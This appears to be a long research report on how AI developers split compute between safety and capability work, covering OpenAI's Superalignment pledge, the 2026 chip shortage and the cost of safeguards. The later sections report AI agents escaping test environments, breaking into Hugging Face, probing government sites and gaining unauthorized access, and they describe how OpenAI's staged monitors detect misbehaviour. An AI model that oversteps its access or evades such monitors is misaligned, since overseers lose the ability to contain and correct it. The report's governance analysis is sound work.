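| The same | Research compute | 6% |
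| The same, plus classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| The same, plus classifiers | Research compute plus classifiers | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability, plus research that helps both | Research compute | 21% |

Every row describes the same chips doing the same work. Anthropic's method resembles the one in the second row, so a rival that announced 11% or even 21% might be doing no more for safety than Anthropic. Even the 4% could be too high, because research with little effect on capability isn't always about safety and may include minor product work.

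### What counts as safety research?

Research that helps with both safety and capability makes the largest difference in the table and is the hardest to classify. For example, a method for detecting when a model cheats on its tests helps researchers find dangerous behavior, but it also helps them train a model that customers will pay more for, so two honest managers could classify the project differently.

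A company under pressure to look safe could also relabel capability research as safety work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would still work if companies did this. They want to limit the compute used to make AI more capable. They think missing capability research is worse than counting some harmless work by mistake, so they count doubtful projects as capability research. How projects that use very little compute are classified hardly matters.

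The most robust definition of capability research would include everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly because they want companies to be free to use their remaining compute for safety. But they accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to identify which projects actually speed up AI.

Their strict approach also suits a minimum safety share, since it stops a company from counting ordinary product training toward the minimum. It works less well as a measure of how much a company does for safety, because some valuable safety work happens while the company trains the models it sells. If regulators gave no credit for that work, companies might favor safety projects that never affect a product.

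Dean and Larsen propose that companies describe perhaps 30 of their non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute labeled non-capability went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time. Someone would still have to recognize that project as mislabeled from its description, which is one reason Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to check such reports.

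### Why counting papers is a poor substitute

Published research is much easier to count than chip-hours. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from their titles which were about safety. The share about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic.

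A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate website, which Finke hadn't included, so the count doesn't show that Anthropic was losing interest in safety. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main models, which makes its safety share look small. All three companies also keep most of their research on improving language models secret, which inflates their safety shares. If a company stopped publishing capability research, its safety share would rise to nearly 100% even if its researchers' work stayed the same.

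Even a complete list of papers wouldn't show how much compute goes to safety, because one safety paper may need thousands of chips for a month while another needs none. Finke acknowledges most of these weaknesses. The post also mentions that safety researchers at Google DeepMind have complained that it is hard to get resources or permission to publish. A few personal reports are weak evidence, but they bear more directly on compute than the paper counts do.

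### What did OpenAI promise?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. That meant a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, though people often remember it as a fifth of OpenAI's compute overall.

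OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after both of its leaders announced they were leaving. About six people who knew the team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

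The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and a 2026 article in The New Yorker put the team's actual allocation at 1 to 2%.

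In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that its computing pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping the pledge. OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had provided so far.

OpenAI is right that it didn't promise all the compute to one team. The original announcement described the new team as the company's main research bet on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and added that many other teams would contribute. But blocking harmful requests to ChatGPT, though also safety work, does little to solve that problem, so OpenAI's letter describes a broader and easier promise than the one it made.

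The four years end in July 2027, so on some readings of the promise, OpenAI may still have time to keep it. Without published figures, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it did.

### How 20% becomes 1%

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The first reading would give the team four times as many chip-hours as either of the others.

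Under all three readings, the promised compute is a fixed amount, but the company was growing very fast. If total compute triples every year, a fixed amount that starts at 5% of the total falls to about 1.7% after one year and about 0.6% after two. The table shows the promised compute as a share of OpenAI's total under each reading.

| Reading of the promise | July 2023 | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
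|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute in every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% in every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Waiting until the last year would therefore make the promise very easy to keep. Safety researchers would get as many chip-hours as under the 5% reading, but years later and after several new generations of models.

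OpenAI's compute grew faster than the table assumes. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so 20% of the earlier fleet was only about 1.2% of the later one. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than the year before. Because OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's, a fixed amount pledged to safety shrank faster as a share of its total than it would have at a typical developer.

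The computing power OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023 might include chips it had ordered but not yet received. If so, it promised more than it would have by counting only the chips it already had.

If the 1 to 2% that The New Yorker reported was a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time, and that total was tripling each year, the team received less than was pledged on both readings. Over the ten months that the team existed, 5% of the 2023 compute would have averaged about 3.3% of the total, so the team received roughly a third to two-thirds of that. On the 20% reading, it received at most about a sixth. OpenAI could answer that other teams' work accounted for the rest.

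### Why did the team get so little?

Scarcity probably played a part, since a company with idle chips would have had little reason to refuse the team's requests. But OpenAI had promised a fraction of compute it had already secured, so it could have kept the promise without new chips by giving other teams less.

A shortage of good projects is a weaker explanation, because the team had ambitious ideas that it couldn't pursue. But it may not have been able to use all the compute it expected. The team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and 20% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 would have been roughly 800 H100-equivalents per person.

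The timing suggests that the team's standing in the company affected its share of OpenAI's compute. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. The sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to get compute for it.

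Another source disagreed, saying the team had trouble getting compute from the beginning. If that is right, the dispute explains less of this trouble, but managers would still appear to have valued other uses of compute more.

After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasized testing the models that OpenAI was developing, whereas the Superalignment team had worked on controlling much more powerful future models. This also suggests a difference in priorities. OpenAI's leaders may have cared about safety but preferred the kind that would help with the next release.

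The vague wording made it easier to give the team lower priority. Without a schedule, no single refusal clearly broke the promise, and managers could expect to provide the compute later. A promise of 5% of all compute in use each quarter, for a defined kind of research, would have made this much harder.

Low priority is therefore the best explanation for how little compute the team got, although scarcity is why it had to compete with other teams. The main evidence missing is how often OpenAI refused those teams' requests. If it refused them just as often, scarcity would explain much more.

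### A third of research budgets, or a quarter of all compute?

Some researchers want companies to guarantee a minimum share of their resources for safety. In 2023, a group that included the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Another option is to reserve 25% of all compute for safety, the level Gan tested in the racing model.

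Reserving a quarter of all compute for safety would usually take more compute than reserving a third of research compute. Anthropic apparently used 60% of its compute for research in 2025. At that share, a third of research compute is 20% of the total, while reserving 25% of the total would take about 42% of research compute if it all came from there. The two minimums are equal only if research uses 75% of all compute. Anthropic's safety research used an estimated 3.6% of its total compute, so the company would have to increase that amount more than fivefold to reach 20% and about sevenfold to reach 25%.

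A budget also includes salaries, so in principle a company could meet the first minimum by hiring people, but in practice it would probably have to shift compute to safety as well. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, and 6% of that is about $250 million. A third of the research budget would be at least $1.4 billion, before counting researchers' pay. To cover the difference without more compute, Anthropic would have had to put over a third of all its non-compute spending into safety.

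The two minimums also affect racing differently. If safety must make up at least a third of research compute, capability research can use at most twice as much compute as safety research, so a company at that limit can expand capability research only if it also expands safety research. If 25% of all compute is reserved for safety, a company could still use the other 75% for capability research, as the companies in Gan's racing model did.

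A company could also meet the first minimum largely by shrinking capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the same proposal, gives an example in which capability research falls to 19% of all compute and non-capability research rises to 11%. That 11% is 37% of research compute, which is enough to pass, but it is far below a quarter of all compute. The proposal therefore caps capability research, at 15% in one version, instead of setting a minimum for safety, so auditors would only need to decide what counts as capability research.

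Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled the choice to fix safety research's share of compute before anyone knows how much good more of it would do. Committing early to a constant share did little harm in the model, unless safety research also advanced capability. That exception could be important, because so much real safety research does advance capability. Gan also notes that the AI Futures Project, where Larsen works, wants a minimum share only for transparent safety research, which would make mislabeled projects easier to spot.

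Safety teams might struggle to use so much compute at first. They would need more researchers and more experiments worth running, so phasing in a minimum over several years would waste less compute than imposing it all at once. A sudden increase would also tempt companies to relabel existing work. In the example with five safety shares, counting research that helps both safety and capability raised the company's share from 6% to 21%, more than halfway to a third, without any new experiments.

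## What do developers cut when computing power runs short?

By the spring of 2026, demand for AI had exceeded what the leading companies' chips could handle. Use of OpenAI's API, through which other businesses build on its models, rose from six billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in Low (2026), *AI's Computing Power Demand Exhausts Global Supply, Constraining Growth*. In the article, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, says the company was giving up projects because it lacked compute.

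### OpenAI closes Sora

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its app for making videos with AI, six months after launch. The decision ended a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters, although no money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

The Journal reported that OpenAI wanted Sora's compute for coding and business products running on its next model. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that a week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told staff to pause all "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. OpenAI kept Sora's research team, which now works on simulating the physical world for robotics.

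In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained why the company closed Sora. OpenAI had two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and not enough compute for even those two. It kept ChatGPT's image generator because that uses the same underlying technology as the main GPT models. Sora needed a separate line of development, so closing it freed engineers as well as chips.

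OpenAI's leaders publicly defended the decision, which is good evidence that they made it, but their motives are less clear. Tangermann, in *Slopped Out*, follows the Journal in attributing the decision to compute rather than Sora's bills or copyright trouble. Boing Boing, in *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*, blames heavy compute use combined with fading user interest, and Axios reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January.

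These explanations are compatible. During a shortage, a product must be more valuable to keep its chips, and Sora's value was falling. A more popular Sora might have survived the same shortage.

### Anthropic rations its subscribers

Anthropic began by encouraging customers to use its model Claude at quieter times. From March 13 to March 28, it doubled usage limits outside the busiest weekday hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

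Before that offer ended, Anthropic also made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster during busy hours, but left weekly limits unchanged. An employee explained the change on X after days of complaints, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. About 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Pro subscribers were affected most, while only about 2% of those on the highest Max tier would notice much difference. Scientific American reports that Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions.

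Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and its API. API customers pay for every token, whereas a heavy subscriber can use more compute than the flat fee covers. Anthropic therefore loses less revenue by limiting subscribers than by limiting API customers.

Large customers were sometimes rationed too. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because Google lacked capacity. Meta told its staff to conserve tokens.

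In May, Anthropic announced that it would rent the Colossus 1 data center from its rival SpaceX. The same day, it stopped reducing Claude Code's limits at peak hours and doubled the tool's five-hour limits, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also asked Meta for compute, but Meta declined, according to 量子位's *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese summary of press reports.

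Anthropic's own statements are reliable evidence of what it did to subscribers. They don't reveal whether its researchers also had to give up chips.

### Google and Noam Shazeer

In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and made him a co-lead of Gemini. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterward. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the note. It is good evidence that the cut happened, because Shazeer was writing to the people affected.

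It is much weaker evidence of why Noam Shazeer left Google. In his public announcement, quoted in The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*, he praises his new colleagues and doesn't mention compute. He also left during a week of departures across the major AI companies, which Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) attributes to competition for talent.

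It is also unclear how much compute constraints contributed to Demis Hassabis's decision to step down as head of Google DeepMind in August. 量子位 links the move partly to long-standing complaints about compute, but Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* cites two people who said he found little satisfaction in being an executive.

Google's management cut the compute available to Shazeer's team, and such decisions can involve the company's most senior people. Cai reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that co-founder Sergey Brin used his influence to steer resources toward AI that improves itself. That account does not connect Brin to the cut in Shazeer's compute. Since Shazeer co-led Gemini, the chips probably moved from one capability project to another.

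Google also chose part of its shortage. It designs AI chips called TPUs, and it sold or rented many of them to rivals while its own researchers were waiting for chips. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* describes a deal that gives Anthropic five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, estimate that over 20% of all TPUs shipped from mid-2026 through 2027 will go directly to Anthropic.

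### How a company hands out its chips

Google's leaders divide capacity among research teams, the company's own products and cloud customers. They do this years in advance, but priorities can change with little notice, according to a source quoted by CNBC, as summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Hoodline (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google has also set up executive councils to balance these uses. OpenAI set research budgets quarterly at the time its Superalignment team was asking for more compute.

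Google keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, which shrinks while the company trains a large model. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, describes this in *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Star.

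Google Brain, one of the two laboratories that Google merged in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, used to allocate chips through an internal market. Each researcher received credits to spend, and the price of chips rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits and borrowed from colleagues who were asleep or on vacation, so a few people could test an unfashionable idea without first persuading an executive.

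Google researchers who need more computing power now have to appeal to their superiors. Anna Goldie, who left to found a startup, complained that she had to ask roughly ten layers of management for permission. When she was about to leave, Google offered her more compute to stay. The company evidently could find chips when it had a strong enough reason, so its refusals reflect a project's priority as well as the total supply.

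Most of these accounts come from people who left Google, several of them to start companies that compete for the same researchers. They have reasons to make Google look bureaucratic. Google says it has a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs with long-term research. But Dai's account is specific, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has confirmed that the company is short of compute in the near term.

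Dai also says that researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini. He had wanted to build AI that understands images better, but after talking with colleagues, he concluded that he couldn't get the compute at Google, and he left. One way to compare how a company treats different teams is to count refused requests for compute, but that count would miss people who never ask.

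### Does serving customers take chips from research?

Lennart Heim, an AI hardware researcher, says that companies constantly trade off research against serving customers. In the simplest version of this view, each chip used to answer customers' questions is one that researchers can't use.

Heim made the same point in the newsletter ChinaTalk, and an anonymous reader objected that research teams receive their budgets in advance and queue enough experiments to keep their chips almost fully used. If so, daily changes in customer demand don't affect the pace of research. The reader gives no evidence, but Google's long-range planning offers some support.

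Anthropic's peak-hour limits are also consistent with the objection. If the company could move chips freely, it could have paused experiments for six hours each weekday morning and used those chips to serve subscribers. It may have moved some, but not enough to avoid the limits.

Managers can change the budgets they set. In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator that drew more demand than the company could meet. Gizmodo quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve users, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". This is the best direct evidence that serving customers can take compute away from research, because Brockman is describing an unflattering decision by his own company.

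Keeping research chips fully used doesn't protect them from such decisions. It just means that every chip taken away stops or delays an experiment.

Research's share of compute can also shrink without research giving up any chips. Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers, then rents 20 more and gives them all to customers. Research still has 60 units, but its share falls from 60% to 50%, and it does not get the 12 units it would have received under the old split. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX may have worked this way, because Anthropic said the new capacity would directly benefit Pro and Max subscribers.

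From hour to hour, a chip that serves customers isn't necessarily one taken from research. The tradeoff is more direct over months, when managers set new budgets and decide who gets new data centers. Even then, research teams compete for compute with more than just customers, as the known episodes show.

| Episode | Who lost compute | Who gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Smaller research projects | A large training run |
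| OpenAI, March 2025 | Research | Users of the image generator |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Sora's users | Coding and business products |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Some subscribers at busy hours | Other customers, apparently |
| Google, 2026 | One of Shazeer's teams | Another project |

Of these five episodes, only OpenAI's image launch clearly moved compute from research to customers. Episodes that reached the press aren't a representative sample, especially so few, but the two at Google suggest that a safety team could lose its chips to a big training run as easily as to paying users.

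### Did safety teams lose compute?

None of these accounts says whether safety teams or the people who test models for dangerous abilities lost compute in 2026, or whether any company protected them from cuts.

The lack of news reports about cuts to safety teams' computing power is only weak evidence about whether such cuts happen. Reporters noticed Sora because it had famous partners and many users, and Shazeer because Google had paid billions for him. A safety team that lost a fifth of its chips would attract much less attention. The press didn't learn how often OpenAI had refused its Superalignment team's requests for computing power until the team was breaking up.

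On the day OpenAI closed Sora, it moved oversight of safety and security from chief executive Sam Altman to other executives so that he could concentrate on raising money and securing compute, Axios reports, citing The Information. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety, and Brockman took over security.

This shows the shortage taking up Altman's attention, but it doesn't show the safety team losing chips. The effect could help or hurt safety research. Chen may understand the team's work better than Altman and have more time for it, but as head of research he is also responsible for projects that compete with it for compute.

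Anthropic's figure of 6% for one week in July shows that safety research continued during the shortage, but not whether its share had changed.

The evidence about long-term research is better. Dai describes paused projects and pressure to help with the next model, and Brockman admits taking chips from research. Cai adds that some of the leaders who left Google in August had given their teams unusual freedom to work on things unrelated to training Gemini, and that Google didn't immediately say what would happen to those projects. Safety research aimed at future models is at the same disadvantage when teams compete for chips, because it may not improve the next product or bring in revenue. But developers also have reasons to protect it that don't apply to a new approach to board games and pictures, such as pressure from governments and the risk of an embarrassing failure. What happened to other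 long-term research is therefore a reason to suspect that safety research suffered too, but it doesn't show that it did.

### Does a shortage improve focus?

Some people welcome the shortage. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, argues that it forces companies to focus, much as a lack of money would, and gives Sora as an example. Dai makes a related point about efficiency. For his startup, he looks for researchers who are used to working with limited resources.

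Sora's closure is a fair example of focus. It is harder to say whether the closure led to more innovation, because nobody can observe how OpenAI's other products would have turned out if Sora had kept its chips.

Focus also works only if managers know which projects will matter. Ioannis Antonoglou, who left Google DeepMind in 2024, thought the company was giving too little compute to post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to particular kinds of work. Two of Cai's sources say that limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's leaders left too little for areas such as coding, where Google then fell behind. Better-organized leaders might have chosen well with the same number of chips, so scarcity wasn't the only problem. But the example shows that managers don't reliably give compute to the best projects when it is scarce.

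Which projects are best also depends on what a company wants. Selling chips to rivals left fewer for Google's own researchers, but it helped the cloud business. Kan and colleagues put Google Cloud's growth at 82% in the second quarter of 2026 and expected it to speed up.

Researchers sometimes leave large developers and continue to pursue good ideas at startups. Goldie says her startup obtained about as much compute as Google had offered her to stay. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, recalls that researchers at top AI companies risked getting no chips if they didn't join the big training runs. He is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally. A startup can do much of this research on models anyone can download, but it can't test a company's unreleased model unless the company provides access. A developer that cuts back on its own tests therefore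 can't count on outsiders to replace them.

Focusing on fewer products could help safety if a company's leaders regard protection against failure as part of their main product. Dropping a video app may free chips for testing, and staff no longer have to police its misuse. CNN notes that copyright holders objected to Sora soon after its launch. Closing the app therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was neglecting resilience, and it might even have saved the safety teams from a cut.

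Cuts to protection are also harder to notice than cuts to a product. Sora's users learned at once what they were losing, and OpenAI lost the Disney deal. Claude's subscribers complained about their new limits within days, and Anthropic lifted the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code within two months. But if a developer halves the number of tests it runs on a new model, its customers and the public won't know, so they can't complain.

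## What do safeguards cost in computing power, and do developers pay for them?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI added safeguards even though it was still short of compute. It stopped some of its training, began monitoring its own models much more closely, and published an estimate of what the monitoring cost. It described these changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

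### Two triggers and a two-week pause

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

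The second trigger came on August 7, when OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

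It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have done without the break-in. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune adds that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing once a model became Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025) is worded a little less strongly. It requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks of a Critical model during development, and a pause is one way to gain time to build them. Under either description, OpenAI had committed to part of this before the break-in.

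### What the 20% covers

OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. In August, the monitoring system covered reinforcement learning and evaluations when they involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It also covered all other internal use of Astra with tools.

This is 20% of only part of the company's compute. Much of its compute was outside the system, including everything that served customers in August. Even within reinforcement learning, the estimate includes only inference, when the model attempts its tasks, and not the compute that then adjusts the model. Readers can easily miss these exclusions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, for example, describes the figure as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

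Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 50 for customers and 50 for research, and monitors tasks that take up 20 of the research units. If monitoring adds a 20% overhead to those tasks, it uses 4 units, or 4% of the company's compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute it monitors, so its real figure could be higher or lower.

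Monitoring took more compute when Astra went on sale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company extended it to all outside customers' use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. If 15 of the 50 customer units in the example run Astra with tools, and the overhead is again 20%, monitoring takes another 3 units and reaches 7% of the company's compute. Monitoring every customer request at that rate would take 10 units instead of 3.

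OpenAI widened its internal monitoring again in the autumn. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

The figure of 4 to 7% of all compute for monitoring comes from invented numbers. It is higher than the estimated 3.6% that Anthropic's safety research used in July, but it doesn't show that OpenAI uses more compute for monitoring than for safety research.

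### Why checking in stages is cheaper

If a developer had a second model of the same size check everything the first one did, the work could take twice as much computing power. Developers avoid this by running a detector that uses little computing power on everything, and a more demanding check only on the cases it flags as suspicious.

Suppose the detector uses 1% as much compute as the original work and sends 5% of the traffic to the second check, which uses as much compute as the work it examines. The overhead is then 1% + 5% × 100%, or 6%, compared with 100% if the second check ran on all the traffic.

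A third stage adds little overhead. If 1 in 100 of the cases that reach the second check go on to an investigation that uses ten times as much compute as the original work, the overhead rises by half a percentage point, to 6.5%. The share of traffic that the first detector flags matters much more. If it flagged 20% of the traffic instead of 5%, the two-stage overhead would be 21%.

OpenAI's system starts with detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They send possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute each stage uses, so an overhead of 20% could mean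 that the detectors pass on a lot of traffic or that each investigation uses a lot of compute.

The first stage can use very little extra compute because it reuses calculations that the model has already done. Researchers at Anthropic compared this approach with a separate filter. Using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased the compute needed for inference by about 25%. Their best detector that reused a model's internal calculations added only as much compute as one more layer would, and a large model has dozens of layers.

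### The falling cost of misuse classifiers

The best public measurements are of a different safeguard, misuse classifiers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block attempts to get dangerous help from Claude, for instance with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an improved version still increased compute use by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

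*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a system that needs much less computing power. The table gives its results, which the software vendor OwnYourAI reproduces. The third column is a rough conversion that assumes the previous generation added 23.7% to computing needs.

| Version | Compute overhead (last generation = 100) | Approximate overhead | Refusals on real traffic |
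|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier, one stage | 150 | 36% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The conversion is uncertain because the last-generation system in these tests refused far fewer requests than the one Anthropic described in 2025, so it may also have used a different amount of compute. Even so, the overhead clearly fell. Moving from one stage to two cut it by about four-fifths, and the production version cut the remainder by almost seven-eighths. The production version was also harder to defeat, with testers finding serious vulnerabilities about a quarter as often as in the last-generation system.

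*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, uses lightweight detectors as a first stage, which takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to have a language model check everything.

These results don't show that OpenAI's 20% overhead is wasteful. A misuse classifier looks for a few forbidden subjects, whereas OpenAI's system must judge whether a long series of actions stayed within what the model was allowed to do. The overhead may well fall as OpenAI improves the system, but the total compute used for monitoring might not. If the overhead halved to 10% while the company monitored twice as much work, monitoring would use as much compute as before.

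### Delay, engineers and lost customers

Safeguards also have drawbacks that a count of chips doesn't measure. The two-week pause in a training run, for example, freed compute rather than using it, and other teams at OpenAI presumably wanted that compute.

OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. If the pause had left a tenth of OpenAI's chips idle, it would have wasted roughly $190 million. By comparison, monitoring that used 4% of the company's compute for a whole year would cost $2 billion. The pause probably hurt OpenAI more by delaying Astra and later models while rivals kept working than by leaving chips idle.

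Delays can also slow research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier in July the company had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. An OpenAI employee wrote that the pause came "at expense to internal acceleration", in a post reproduced in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

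The safeguards also took a lot of engineering time. OpenAI had to isolate its research workloads from the internet and from one another, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. Extra chips wouldn't have made that work much faster. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first, so in this case safety research got priority over capability research for scarce engineering time.

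Safeguards also burden customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops, which can waste the compute it has already used. OpenAI also gave up some sales to security companies by initially limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

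It didn't charge customers for its internal monitoring. A spokesperson told The Register that the company would absorb that cost, The Next Web reports.

### The second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research agent gained limited access to the internet from a test environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its latest models but kept ChatGPT and the API running.

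OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

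OpenAI did lose compute directly in this pause, because it decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one with more work on alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. The loss included much of the compute already used on the old run, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed the amount. The company considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, so it was now willing to give up a lot over a smaller failure.

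In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This requirement would be a lasting source of delay. Writing the documents takes little compute but a lot of skilled staff time.

### Anthropic's case against pausing

Four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models didn't require one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said these safeguards prevent the kind of misbehavior that might make a pause necessary.

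This is a reasonable position if the safeguards work. A developer that runs good safeguards every day may not need to stop and build them in a hurry. But Anthropic hasn't published its own monitoring overhead, so outsiders can't tell whether it already had comparable protection or was just spending less compute on it. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, after receiving internet access by mistake.

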